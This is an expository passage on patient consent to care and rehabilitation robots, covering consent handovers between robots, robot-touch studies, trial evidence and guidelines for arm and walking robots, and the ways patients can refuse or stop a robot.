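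People also give answers other than yes or no. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a diner covers a wine glass with one hand and says "not yet", which withholds consent for the moment without refusing it. The diner could also attach a condition, such as accepting only one kind of wine. A robot that is told "not yet" should stop and ask again later, and one that is told "only if the water is warm" should check the water.

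Consent doesn't excuse everything, either. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of Massachusetts, where consent is no defence to a charge of assault and battery with a dangerous weapon. By analogy, the robot shouldn't exceed the force limit that protects Rosa's shoulder, even if she asks it to push harder.

Sarathy and colleagues' article has no experiments, and the legal categories of consent vary between countries. They don't propose giving robots legal status, so any claim for an unwanted touch would be against a person or a company. The categories are still useful to designers because each one requires different evidence before the robot moves.

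### Consent to data is not consent to touch

Robotics researchers often treat consent as a question about information, such as whether the robot may record someone and who sees the recording. Lintvedt, a Norwegian legal scholar, argues in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) that the field uses "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and focuses on informational privacy, although a robot's body also intrudes on physical privacy.

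The thesis *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* similarly criticizes robot ethics for generally reducing privacy to the appropriate distribution of information. The HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* page, a guide for robot designers, does this mildly. It sensibly describes consent as a persistent challenge rather than a one-time checkbox, but ties it to awareness and control of data flows.

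A patient might let a robot move her arm but refuse to let it film her, or the reverse. A signed data protection form settles only whether the robot may film her. If she later changes her mind, the clinic can delete a recording but can't undo a touch. Permission for contact must therefore come first, and it must be possible to stop the contact while it is happening.

Lintvedt goes further and argues that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or even impossible to obtain, because their intentions and capabilities are so complex. This seems too strong as a general claim. Patients consent to anaesthetics without knowing how the drugs work, but they do need to understand what will happen to them and what might go wrong. Her argument applies to a robot whose behaviour even its maker can't predict, since nobody could tell the patient what she is agreeing to. The outer limits suggested above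 for learning robots partly solve this problem, because Rosa can understand "it will never push harder than this" without understanding the program.

### When one robot hands over to another

Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, considers what happens when the robot that received permission passes the job to another robot. His argument is that consent becomes less specific and less valid at every handover. He gives four reasons:

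- Irreversibility: many physical actions can't be undone.
- Decay over time: the patient may have changed her mind since she agreed.
- Lost context: the later robots don't have the conditions and preferences that came with the original permission.
- Ambiguity: each robot interprets a vague phrase such as "help me in the kitchen", and several reasonable interpretations in a row can end far from what the person meant.

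In his main example, a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The robot nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medication, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to give it to the patient three hours later. The patient never agreed to take medicine from the bedside robot, although no single handover looks unreasonable.

Haklidir proposes a score between 0 and 1 that decides when a robot must ask again:

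Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × delay + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × ambiguity

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Haklidir sets irreversibility at 0.6 for an oral medicine and ambiguity at 0.3 for "daily care". A chain of three out of a maximum of five gives 0.6, and a delay of three hours out of a maximum of eight gives 0.375. The weighted terms add up to 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495, which is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask. Moving the patient's pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

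The weights and threshold are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. With no delay, the medicine would score 0.42, below the threshold. By the score alone, the patient would be asked only if the medicine arrived more than 72 minutes after the original permission. The length of the delay is a strange basis for deciding whether to ask. A better reason to ask is that the patient never agreed to medication, which a separate part of Haklidir's design does check.

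That part records who consented, to which actions, in which places or on which parts of the body, between what times, with what exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on. The robot may not pass it on unless the person allows it. For Rosa, the record might allow an arm robot to guide her weak hand and forearm from 10:00 to 10:45 on Thursday, exclude her shoulder, and forbid any handover. These entries cover most questions about scope, but a designer would have to add fields for force and software version.

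Haklidir also defines a measure of "scope creep", the share of a later robot's supposed permissions that the person never gave. If the bedside robot's record lists ten permitted actions and the patient agreed to only six, the scope creep is 0.4.

Some actions need fresh consent whatever the score, including surgical cuts, throwing away belongings, and physical contact with a vulnerable person. Taken literally, this rule requires a robot to ask a frail patient before every touch. Haklidir himself warns that people who face too many requests start to approve them without thinking.

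He has not tested the scheme with robots or patients, and it doesn't yet cover a patient who withdraws consent while the chain is under way. It also assumes that the original consent was free. But the gap the scheme addresses seems real. Haklidir compares four European laws and finds that none deals with consent passing between machines. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes manufacturers assess the hazards of people and robots sharing a space, but doesn't require a robot to check that anyone has agreed to what it is about to do. It would help to follow the simple hospital rule that whoever is about to touch the patient asks.

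### The Georgia Tech nursing-robot experiment

Chen, King and colleagues (2013) at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested how people react when a robot touches them, and whether it helps if the robot speaks first. *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* analyses the results of 56 students aged 18 to 29, half of them women. Each student lay on a hospital bed with one forearm bare. A human-sized robot, Cody, lowered a towel-covered paddle onto the forearm, wiped 14 cm in one direction and back, and withdrew. It pressed with about 2.4 newtons, roughly the weight of a 250 g packet of butter. An experimenter sat nearby with a stop button.

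The movement was the same for everyone, but what the robot said and when it spoke varied. This gave four groups of 14:

| | Robot spoke before the touch | Robot spoke after the touch |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." | "I have rubbed your arm. I have cleaned you." |
| Comforting | "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." | The same words |

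In every group the robot added that the doctor would come shortly.

Students were less accepting of touch meant to comfort them than of touch meant for cleaning. Ten of the 28 students in the comforting groups agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning groups. The comforting groups also rated the touch as less necessary, at 2.9 out of 7 compared with 4.8.

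Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, found the same preference when 163 people watched videos of a robot with a patient. Viewers rated the appropriateness of a touch to take his temperature at 7.3 out of 9, and a comforting pat at 4.5. They were judging touch to someone else, but the two studies together suggest that purpose is part of what people agree to. If Rosa lets a robot wash her arm, she hasn't agreed to let it stroke her arm to cheer her up, even if the movements are identical.

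The warning had the opposite effect to the one Chen and colleagues expected. Students whom the robot warned before touching them reported more arousal (feeling worked up) and a less positive mood, and were more inclined to wish that it hadn't touched them. Only the difference in arousal remained significant after correction for eleven comparisons.

The experiment compared a spoken signal with a visible one, so it doesn't show that robots needn't warn people. The comforting "warning" never mentioned touch, so half of the students in the warned condition couldn't tell from the robot's words that it was about to touch them. The unwarned students did get a kind of warning, because the arm took seven seconds to reach them. Sensors on the fingers of 40 students showed that sweating, a sign of arousal, rose about as much during this reach as it did during the speech in the warned groups.

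The spoken warning was also badly designed. The robot stood silent for at least two minutes and then suddenly talked, and three of the warned students wrote that its voice startled them. One called it "thundering". When the researchers asked all the students how to make the interaction more comfortable, 15 wanted some warning before the touch, and 11 of them hadn't received one.

The participants were healthy young people who had volunteered to meet a robot, and nearly nine in ten were engineering students. The robot touched them only on the forearm. A patient who can't move away, or whom the robot is about to wash between the legs, has more reason to want notice before it touches them.

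The more basic problem is that the students' ratings don't measure permission, since people can enjoy a surprise they never agreed to. The students had signed a consent form and heard about the risk of "undesirable contact", but they didn't know that the robot was going to touch them on purpose. In the terms of Sarathy and colleagues, the first touch had at best presumed consent. The second time, everyone knew what was coming and lay down again, which is fair evidence of actual consent, although they enjoyed it less. The robot never asked a question, so the experiment didn't test how people feel when a robot asks first and waits for the answer.

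### Showing where the touch will come

When a robot reaches slowly, people can tell that it is about to touch them, but not always where. In *Mirror Skin*, Wagmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose covering a robot with a display that shows a live image of the body part the robot is about to touch. The image appears on the part of the robot that will make contact. A small portrait shows whether the robot will touch the person or is inviting the person to touch it.

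A virtual-reality study compared a display of upcoming touches with ordinary gestures and gaze. Its 12 participants, aged 22 to 31, had to say who would touch whom, and where. They were right 82% of the time with gestures and gaze, and 97% of the time when the display came on before the robot moved. Their average response time fell from 5.1 to 2.3 seconds. With gestures, they found it hard to tell which of several neighbouring parts of the arm the robot was reaching for, which suggests that Cody's reach was an imprecise warning.

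The robot always stopped before contact, so the study doesn't show how people feel about the touch itself. A display also doesn't help patients who are lying face down or have poor eyesight. But two seconds of clear notice give patients time to object, if the robot waits for an objection.

Another approach is to let the person initiate contact. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a robot accompanied 24 healthy adults aged 68 to 88 along a hospital corridor. In one condition it held out its arm, said "Please place your hand on my wrist", and set off only after the person had taken hold. In the others the person linked arms with it, rested a forearm on it, or walked beside it without contact. An experimenter walking behind controlled the robot.

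Participants felt safer and more comfortable when they held the robot's wrist or rested a forearm on it than when they walked without contact, though their stress rose slightly during the interaction. Having the robot wait for the person to take hold is an elegant way to get consent, because the person gives permission by making contact and withdraws it by letting go.

The experimenters assigned the contact conditions, so the results don't show how many people would have chosen to touch the robot. Leven and colleagues mention an earlier nursing home study that did offer a choice, in which only one of four participants walked in contact with the robot. Letting the patient initiate contact also can't work for many of the people who most need help. Someone who can't lift an arm can't take hold of a robot, and a robot that washes a patient's back has to touch the patient.

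*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses unavoidable contact. When a robot arm reaches across a patient to wash the far arm, it may also press on the stomach and shoulder, and easing the pressure in one place can increase it in another. In a simulated bed bath, the robot's arm touched seven regions of the body along the way. PrioriTouch learns from the person's complaints which region to protect first.

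One approach starts from a survey of 98 people, many of them with disabilities, who marked where on a body map of 37 regions they would accept a robot's touch. The starting force limit for each region is 0.7 × the force at which people typically feel pain there × a sensitivity ratio, which is the number of people who chose that region divided by the number who chose the most popular one. If people typically feel pain at 100 newtons in a region, and half as many people chose it as chose the most popular region, the robot's limit there is 35 newtons. When the person says something like "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot backs off, tests new priorities in a simulation, and then continues.

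Seven of eight people who tried this method in a real bed-bathing task preferred it to a simpler one, though none had a visible mobility limitation. In a separate test, ten of 11 people preferred describing their discomfort in words to giving the robot a number in newtons.

Using survey preferences to set how hard a robot presses makes contact more comfortable, but preferring a kind of touch isn't the same as permitting it. The survey shows what people in general accept, and the individual can correct the robot only after it has pressed too hard. The robot touches a region that few people chose more gently, when it ought to ask the person about it. The survey would be more useful for deciding which questions to ask first.

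### A bed bath with 40 contacts

Sarathy and colleagues say that an elder-care robot shouldn't have to get approval for every motor movement, because that would be burdensome and might spoil the interaction. But asking only once, for permission to do everything, is not often enough.

Suppose a robot gives Rosa a bed bath in 40 contacts: four on her face, six on each arm, six on her chest and belly, six on her back, eight on her legs, and four on her groin and buttocks. She doesn't mind the robot washing her, except on her groin and buttocks, which she would rather leave to her daughter. The robot Cody took about 21 seconds to reach, wipe and withdraw, so 40 contacts would take about 14 minutes. Cody's spoken lines lasted about seven seconds, so if Rosa needs another three to answer, each request for her consent takes about ten seconds.

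| Robot asks | Requests | Time added | Unwanted contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole bath | 1 | 10 seconds | 4, unless Rosa interrupts |
| Once per body region | 7 | 70 seconds | 0 |
| Before every contact | 40 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 0, if she is still paying attention |

Asking for consent once can work if the request is a good one. For example, if the robot asks whether there is anywhere it should avoid, Rosa can exclude her groin at the start. But she has to think ahead about every part of a procedure she may never have had. Her memory is also patchy, so ten minutes later she may not remember agreeing to any of it.

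Asking Rosa before every contact makes her bath nearly 50% longer and probably protects her less than it seems to. The questions about her groin are numbers 37 to 40, and after 36 harmless questions she may well be saying yes automatically. She would also have to refuse four times to keep the robot away from her groin.

Asking once per body region adds about 8% to the length of the bath. The robot asks roughly every two minutes, often enough to remind Rosa what is going on, and each question is about something she can picture. This seems the best of the three options for most patients. Once the patient has agreed to a region, the robot can announce each contact there without asking permission again.

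If a robot will rest its arm on a patient's stomach while washing her far arm, it should say so when it asks to wash that arm. It may need to ask about the chest and stomach separately. It should also ask again partway through washing a region of the body if it needs to press harder than before, if another machine or a remote operator takes over, or if the bath has been interrupted.

The robot can carry over Rosa's refusals to the next bath more safely than her permissions. If it wrongly assumes that she still doesn't want it to wash her groin, her daughter has some extra work, and Rosa can correct it. But if it wrongly assumes that she still agrees to it washing the rest of her body, it touches her against her will.

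## What patients need to know before agreeing to robot therapy

Rosa's consent means little if she misunderstands what the robot can do for her, however carefully her therapist asks for it. In the Montgomery case of 2015, the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor ought to know that this particular patient would. The same test works for benefits. Rosa would want to know whether the robot is likely to help her use her arm, and whether ordinary therapy would help as much. She would also want to know what could go wrong, how much time the robot therapy takes, who will be watching, and what happens to the rest of her therapy if she says no.

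### The largest trial of an arm robot

Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, recruited 770 adults at four British National Health Service (NHS) centres between 2014 and 2018. Their first strokes had occurred between one week and five years earlier. Most had very little use of the affected arm, and the median score was 3 on a test that runs from 0 to 57.

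A computer assigned patients at random to three groups. One group trained on the MIT-Manus robotic gym, a set of machines that guide the shoulder, elbow, wrist and hand. Another practised everyday tasks with a therapist. Both groups trained for 45 minutes three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of their usual care. The third group had usual care only. The main outcome was whether a patient's score had risen by a set amount after three months. The required rise ranged from 3 points for the weakest arms to 6 for the strongest.

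| | Robot training | Same time with a therapist | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 257 | 259 | 254 |
| Better use of the arm at three months | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Better use of the arm at six months | 47% | 54% | 44% |
| Had a serious adverse event | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| Average cost of care over six months | £5,387 | £4,451 | £3,785 |

None of the differences in arm use was statistically significant. The best estimate is that two more people in every 100 improved with the robot than with usual care, but the confidence interval ranges from about eight fewer to about 17 more. Rodgers and colleagues attributed none of the serious adverse events to the training. They think the robot and therapist groups probably had more recorded because staff saw them so often.

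The information Rosa needs depends on whether the robot would add to her therapy or replace some of it. If it adds to her usual sessions, the relevant comparison is 44% with 42%, and the main thing she gives up is time. If it replaces hours with a therapist, the comparison is 44% with 50%. The robot group also scored lower on daily activities such as washing and dressing than the group that spent the same time with a therapist, although the difference was too small for most patients to notice. A clinic that uses robots to save therapists' time should therefore tell patients so.

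### Better movement, but not an easier day

The robot's one benefit was in arm movement, where the robot group finished about 2.8 points ahead of the usual-care group on a scale from 0 to 66. But researchers generally think a patient needs a gain of 4 or 5 points to notice a difference. Rodgers and colleagues suggest several reasons why the gain didn't carry over into everyday use: the robot programme included no gripping or pinching, many household tasks need both hands, and patients may have had too little advice on how to use their improved movement at home.

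A smaller trial showed the same pattern, though the robot did better in it. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-assisted therapy in stratified intervention*, gave 53 patients in Shanghai half an hour a day of either robot training or conventional arm therapy for four weeks. They matched the robot to each patient's stage of recovery, so that it moved the weakest arms by itself and resisted the stronger ones. Among the 48 who finished, the robot group gained 7.9 points on the movement scale and the conventional group gained 4.8, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much their daily activities improved. Rosa might get better at reaching the targets on the screen without finding it any easier to button a cardigan.

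Reviews of earlier trials were more encouraging. *Electromechanical-assisted training for improving arm function and disability after stroke*, a review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 45 trials from before 2018 with 1,619 participants in total. It found small improvements in daily activities, arm function and strength. The effect on arm function was 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the robot groups would do better than one from the comparison groups about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the robot made no difference.

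This was still Cochrane's current review of arm robots in May 2026, but it is a weak basis for telling Rosa what to expect. Its largest trial had 127 participants, and the review predates RATULS, which alone had nearly half as many participants as all 45 of the review's trials combined. The review also pooled trials that compared robots with quite different things, including no treatment. According to Rodgers and colleagues, its most common measure of "arm function" was the movement scale, which is the one on which robots do best. Boardsworth et al. (2025) found that results depend significantly on features of the device and the training programme, so a therapist should look for trials of the machine that Rosa will use.

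### Why the English guideline advises against arm robots

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England. Since 2023, NICE's *Stroke rehabilitation in adults* has recommended that services not offer robot training as part of arm rehabilitation.

NICE's *Robot-assisted arm training* added 30 newer trials to Cochrane's 45. Most of the evidence was of very low quality, and one lay member of the committee worried that manufacturers had paid for some of the studies. The committee gave most weight to RATULS because it was large, publicly funded and at low risk of bias. The committee concluded that robots can strengthen the arm but, according to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, thought patients would care more about using the arm and managing daily activities. It also concluded that the machines cost too much for what they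 achieve.

The lay members preferred a physiotherapist to "being left alone with a machine". They said setting up the robot, explaining it and dealing with faults used up valuable therapy time. One, who had trained on a robot, thought it might have helped his strength for a while but had no lasting effect on what he could do. These are a few people's impressions, but patients would want to know about these things, and trials seldom measure them.

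The committee found no evidence that the robots cause harm, and saw no clinical reason for hospitals that already own one to stop using it for patients whose main goal is a stronger arm. So a therapist in England could reasonably put Rosa on an arm robot. Rosa should still hear that the national advice is against it and why the hospital is suggesting it for her, even if the only reason is that the hospital has bought the machine.

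According to *Recommendations for Upper Limb Motor Recovery* (2024), the guideline for the UK and Ireland, also from 2023, advises that patients should ideally have robotic arm therapy as part of a clinical trial. But NICE's committee thought the existing evidence was ample and asked for no further research.

### Walking robots

The evidence for walking machines is better. *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke* (2025), the current Cochrane review, combines 101 trials with 4,224 participants. People who trained on a machine as well as having physiotherapy were probably more likely to end up walking independently (odds ratio 1.65), meaning they could walk 15 metres without help or supervision, with a cane if necessary. The reviewers estimate that for every nine patients who have the training, one more walks independently.

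The machines made hardly any difference to how fast people walked (0.05 metres per second faster) or how far they walked in six minutes (11 metres further). It is also unclear whether the benefit to independent walking lasts. Only eight trials, with 569 participants, measured it after training ended, and their combined result is compatible with a large benefit or none. Some trials included people who could already walk by themselves, so the one-in-nine figure may not apply to a particular patient.

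NICE's advice on walking machines, which dates from 2013, recommends them only within a research study. In a hospital that follows it, a patient who agrees to use a walking robot is therefore agreeing to take part in research.

New trials of robot therapy don't always separate the effect of the robot from the effect of extra treatment. In *Effects of adding R-BoT + plus verticalization-based robotic locomotor training*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a tilting table that moves the legs, in 49 Korean patients who could not walk independently. Patients who used the table became more independent in walking than those who had conventional rehabilitation alone. However, they also had ten more hours of treatment, because their 20 half-hour sessions on the table were added to the same conventional programme.

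Ten more hours with a physiotherapist might have helped as much as the robot therapy in Kim's trial. Todhunter-Brown, Sellers and colleagues (2025), in *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, reviewed 267 trials of ordinary rehabilitation, excluding those on arm function. They found low-certainty evidence that extra sessions added to usual care may improve daily activities, balance and walking speed. Kim's trial is good evidence that more treatment helps, but patients can't tell from it whether the robot itself made the difference.

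### What clinicians read about robots

Few therapists have time to read every trial in full, so many will rely on the abstract, the summary at the top of a paper. In *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026) checked the abstracts of 160 randomised trials that compared robot therapy with therapy without a robot. "Spin" means reporting that makes results look better than they are. Two raters scored each abstract on a seven-item checklist, and 97% had at least one fault. Ninety per cent did not mention adverse events, and 77% presented a main result that was not statistically significant as evidence that the treatment worked.

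The 97% figure sounds worse than it is, because an abstract needed only one fault to be counted. The raters were also strict. When a trial named no main outcome, they treated every outcome as a main one, though an abstract has no room for 20 results. Still, about 130 of the 160 abstracts had at least two faults, so failure to mention adverse events can't explain the whole problem. That omission was also the easiest fault to judge, as the raters agreed on it 96% of the time, compared with 73% for overenthusiastic interpretation.

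Much of the overenthusiasm came from comparing patients with their own earlier scores instead of with the other group. Most people improve somewhat after a stroke whatever treatment they have. In RATULS, 44% of the robot group could use their arm better after three months, but so could 42% of the usual care group. A reader given only the first figure would badly overrate the robot. Tier and colleagues excluded trials with more than two groups, so RATULS was not in their sample. The RATULS abstract reports the disappointing main result and the serious adverse events.

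Kim's abstract concludes that the robot benefits trunk control, although it reports no significant difference between the two groups in overall trunk control. That conclusion rests on an exploratory analysis of the patients who started with the poorest control. One of the trial's authors works for a company with the same name as the robot's maker.

A therapist who relies on such abstracts will probably promise too much. Tier and colleagues cite an experiment with 300 clinicians in which those who read a distorted abstract of a cancer trial rated the treatment as more beneficial. The therapist can also learn almost nothing about harm, because when an abstract doesn't mention adverse events, there may have been none or nobody may have recorded them. Liu and colleagues, for instance, report in the body of their paper that there were no adverse events, but leave this out of the abstract.

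Cochrane's summary for the public concludes that clinics can use the devices because trials seldom described injuries and pain, but that follows only if the trials looked for these harms. A therapist who can't find a rate for them should tell the patient that the rate is unknown rather than call the robot safe. A clinic can also record what happens to its own patients and give them those figures.

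### When the therapy is also research

In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues used the term "therapeutic misconception" for mistaking research for personal treatment. They had interviewed people in psychiatric studies and found that many believed staff had chosen their treatment to suit them, when researchers had assigned it by chance.

In ordinary treatment, Rosa's therapist recommends the robot because it seems right for her, and changes the plan if it isn't working. In a trial like RATULS, a computer randomly assigns her to get the robot or not. The protocol sets the number and length of her sessions, and she has extra assessments so that researchers can compare the groups. The trial is meant to find out what will help future patients, and although Rosa may benefit, it isn't designed around her needs. Her consent to treatment therefore doesn't count as consent to take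 part in the trial.

Hope makes the misconception likely after a stroke, when a patient may have suddenly lost the use of a hand. Rodgers and colleagues note that patients call loss of arm function one of the most distressing long-term consequences of stroke, and that half of those with reduced arm function early on still have problems four years later. An invitation to train on an advanced machine can easily look like the way to recover, especially when it comes from the hospital already treating the patient. In RATULS, the same therapists delivered the robot training and the enhanced therapy, so a participant would have seen little outward difference between research and care. Patients who join a trial soon after a stroke are also likely to improve during it, which can seem to confirm that the robot was the right treatment.

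The RATULS trial lost 20% of its usual-care group, compared with 10% of each of the other groups. Most of those who withdrew from usual care in the first three months did so because they were disappointed with their assignment. They may have understood that assignment was random, but their disappointment suggests that they expected the extra training to work, when the trial was run because nobody knew whether it would. The researchers considered offering the training to the usual-care group afterwards, but this wasn't feasible. Patients should know before joining such a trial if they won't be offered the training later.

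Rosa can be hopeful and still give valid consent, so a researcher needn't talk her out of her hope. The researcher only needs to check that she understands the arrangement, for instance by asking who decides which treatment she gets and why the hospital is running the study. If she answers that her therapist will pick whatever is best for her, she hasn't yet consented to the trial, even if she has signed the form.

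### What a therapist could tell Rosa

The explanation should include the alternatives actually available to Rosa. NICE recommends that services offer repeated practice of tasks such as reaching, grasping and moving objects. It also suggests considering mirror therapy, in which the patient moves the good arm while watching its reflection where the weak one would be. Another option is constraint-induced movement therapy, which restrains the good arm so that the weak one has to work. It suits only people who can already extend their wrist and fingers a little, and it can cause falls, low mood and tiredness.

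Extra time with a therapist had the best result in RATULS, but patients may not be offered it. Rodgers and colleagues calculated that it was too expensive by the NHS's usual standard, at least when given one-to-one. If Rosa can only choose between the robot and no extra therapy, the therapist should tell her, because she might otherwise turn down the robot expecting to get more time with a therapist.

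She also needs to know who will be with her. In nearly all the trials NICE reviewed, someone supervised the training, but not always closely. In one trial, patients trained alone, with a therapist within shouting distance. In another, a therapist stayed for the first four sessions, then just set up the machine and left. NICE's committee noted that nobody knows whether less supervision changes the results. So a clinic that plans to have one therapist supervise several robots can't assume that the figures from RATULS, where each patient had a therapist, will apply.

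For an arm robot like Rosa's, used on top of ordinary therapy, the evidence would support something like this:

> "This machine would hold your weak hand and help it reach for targets. You'd use it for 45 minutes, three times a week, for 12 weeks, on top of your usual therapy. In the biggest study, 44 out of 100 people who did this could use their arm better after three months, compared with 42 out of 100 who had only their usual therapy, so the machine may make little or no difference. Your arm may get a bit stronger, but that probably won't make washing or dressing easier. Spending the same time practising everyday tasks with a therapist worked about as well or slightly better, but we can't offer you that here. The machine may make your arm or shoulder sore. Serious harm seems to be rare, but many studies report little about problems, so I can't tell you how often they happen. I'll set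 it up and stay in the room. You can stop at any time. If you say no, you'll keep all the therapy you have now."

This explanation takes a minute or two. The therapist would have to adapt the details to the clinic and should not make the numbers sound more exact than they are. The average age in RATULS was 61, and many trials exclude people with serious memory or thinking problems, so the figures may apply less well to Rosa than to a younger patient with a good memory. She should also get the explanation in writing, and the therapist should ask her to repeat the main points in her own words.

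If the robot were part of a trial, the therapist would also need to tell Rosa that a computer will decide whether she gets it, that the study is meant to help future patients and may not help her, and that she may not be able to have the robot afterwards. Ideally, someone other than her own therapist would explain this, since she may find it hard to refuse a person she relies on every week.

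## How a patient refuses or stops a robot

Rosa's therapist has told her that she can stop at any time, but whether she can depends on which signals she can give and which of those the robot can detect.

### Ways of saying no

| Signal | What can pick it up | Who can't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, for instance "stop" or "not yet" | A microphone with speech recognition | People with slurred speech, a breathing tube or aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) |
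| Pressing a button | The switch itself | People who can't reach or press it, or who forget what it is for |
| Turning the head away | A camera that tracks the face | People with little neck movement, and anyone lying face down |
| Closing the mouth | A camera, or a force sensor in the spoon | People whose jaw muscles are too weak to keep it closed |
| Going limp | Force sensors, or electrodes on the skin over a muscle | People whose limb is already limp |
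| Pushing or pulling away | Force sensors, or a pressure-sensitive covering on the robot | People too weak to shift the machine, and people with spasms |

The button is the least ambiguous of these, since people seldom press a stop button unless they want the robot to stop. But Rosa can't use a button on the robot's frame if her good hand can't reach it, and with her patchy memory she may forget it is there. A spoken command doesn't require reaching, but strokes often damage speech. Since some patients will be unable to use any given signal, a robot should accept several and stop when it receives any one of them.

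Robots are most likely to respond wrongly to a limp arm. Some rehabilitation robots give more help when the patient's own effort falls, so if a patient gives up and lets her arm hang, the robot will move it along the path more firmly than before. The robot should stop and check, also because she may have fallen asleep or fainted.

A designer can avoid some of these problems by making the robot wait for a sign of willingness. In one mode of the Nyam feeding robot, the spoon came only when the patient opened their mouth, so patients could refuse by keeping it closed. If the camera lost sight of the face, no food arrived, which is a less harmful error than pressing a spoon against closed lips. But the sign can be ambiguous, since people also open their mouths to yawn or talk. The method also doesn't suit every task. Holding down a switch to show willingness throughout a 45-minute arm session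 would tire a weak hand, and a hand in spasm might not be able to let go.

### Can Rosa push the robot away?

The simple arm robot described earlier pulls with a force of k(p − x), its stiffness times the hand's distance from the planned path. Many controllers also include damping, a resistance that grows with the speed of the hand, as if it were moving through thick liquid:

F = k(p − x) − bv

Here b is the damping coefficient and v is the hand's velocity. If Rosa pulls her hand 10 cm off the path and holds it there, the damping force is zero. The robot then pulls back with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, and with 100 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre.

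Whoever sets the robot's stiffness, k, decides whether Rosa can push her way out of the exercise. If her weak arm can push with 30 newtons, her hand stops where her push equals the robot's pull, at a distance of 30/k from the path. That is 15 cm on the softer setting, which is enough to take her hand out of the exercise, but only 3 cm on the stiffer one. A therapist glancing at the screen might then think the session was going well, even though Rosa was pushing against the robot with all her strength.

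In the doctoral thesis *Safety first in rehabilitation robots!*, Bessler pressed a rigid cuff against 15 healthy people, who began to feel discomfort at a median of 100 newtons. The threshold ranged from 40 newtons to more than 230, and the test included no patients. Bessler also found that injuries from rehabilitation robots often come from excessive force on the body.

Even on the soft setting, the robot's program can stop Rosa from pulling free. Damping adds resistance in proportion to speed, so a sudden pull made in fright is harder than a slow one. With a damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre, the robot adds 10 newtons of resistance when Rosa snatches her hand away at half a metre per second. At 10 cm off the path, the total resistance is 30 newtons, which is the most force she can exert.

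The planned position also keeps moving. If it moves away from Rosa's hand at 5 cm per second while she holds still, the robot pulls with 10 newtons after one second, 20 after two and 30 after three, and then drags her hand along. Making the robot softer only delays this if the plan keeps advancing. The engineer can fix this by freezing the planned position whenever her hand is more than a few centimetres from it, and by capping the force below what she can resist that day.

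The 20-newton cap limits how much a robot can help the weakest patients. An adult's arm weighs roughly 35 newtons, so the robot couldn't lift a limp one without a sling or table to take some of the weight. The more help a patient needs, the more force the robot has to apply and the less she can resist it. Pushing back can therefore be a good way for someone like Rosa to refuse, but a person who can barely move her arm needs a different signal.

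### Robots that move on the patient's own muscle signal

HAL, a Japanese exoskeleton for walking, lets the patient control it by trying to move her legs. After a stroke or spinal injury, nerve signals often still reach the leg muscles but are too weak to move the joint. Electrodes detect the muscle activity, and the motors then help with the step. If the patient doesn't try to walk, HAL should not move her legs. Most other exoskeletons move the legs along a set pattern whether or not the patient is trying.

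For *Robot-assisted voluntary initiation reduces control-related difficulties of initiating joint movement* (2018), Grüneberg, Kadone and colleagues interviewed 20 HAL patients aged 12 to 79 at a hospital in Tsukuba. All 20 said they had started the walking themselves. This is weak evidence about refusal, because the interviews included only people who had completed the programme and left out anyone who had chosen to stop.

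However, 18 of the 20 said they felt an urge to walk once they were in the suit and ready. Of the 17 who answered a further question, 11 said they could do nothing about the urge and just had to walk. Healthy people might say something similar about ordinary walking, but these answers suggest that a step can start in the patient's own muscles without her having decided to take it.

HAL's program also treats any signal in the leg muscles as an intention to move, whatever the patient's diagnosis. Spasms and bracing the legs to resist both produce electrical activity, so either might start the machine. This design protects a patient who refuses by relaxing much better than one who refuses by tensing up. The patient who tenses up would still need a button or a voice command. A patient whose muscles produce no usable signal can't work the machine at all.

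### Arms that withdraw when pushed

Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, covered an industrial robot arm with ten pressure-sensitive pads and programmed it to pull away when someone pressed on it. They compared three movements. The arm either folded back towards its base by the same amount wherever the person touched it, imitated the reflexes of a human arm, or moved the pressed pad directly away from the person's hand.

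The 15 people who tried all three most often picked the fixed movement as the one that felt safest, although they judged moving directly away from the hand the most appropriate reaction to touch. Babayeva and colleagues conclude that people care most about predictability. That seems plausible for someone standing beside a robot arm, but the direction matters more for a patient in bed, because an arm that always folds towards its base could sweep across her if she is lying in between.

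A care robot's program would need two other changes. The arm ignored any push that raised the pressure in a pad by less than 6 hectopascals, a threshold the researchers chose by trial on their own robot. A frail patient's hardest push might fall below it. After withdrawing, the arm returned to where it had been and resumed its task. This makes sense after an accidental bump, but if Rosa pushed away an arm that was washing her, she would have to push it away again every few seconds until it finished or she gave up. The arm should stay back until she says it may return.

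### Refusal or spasticity?

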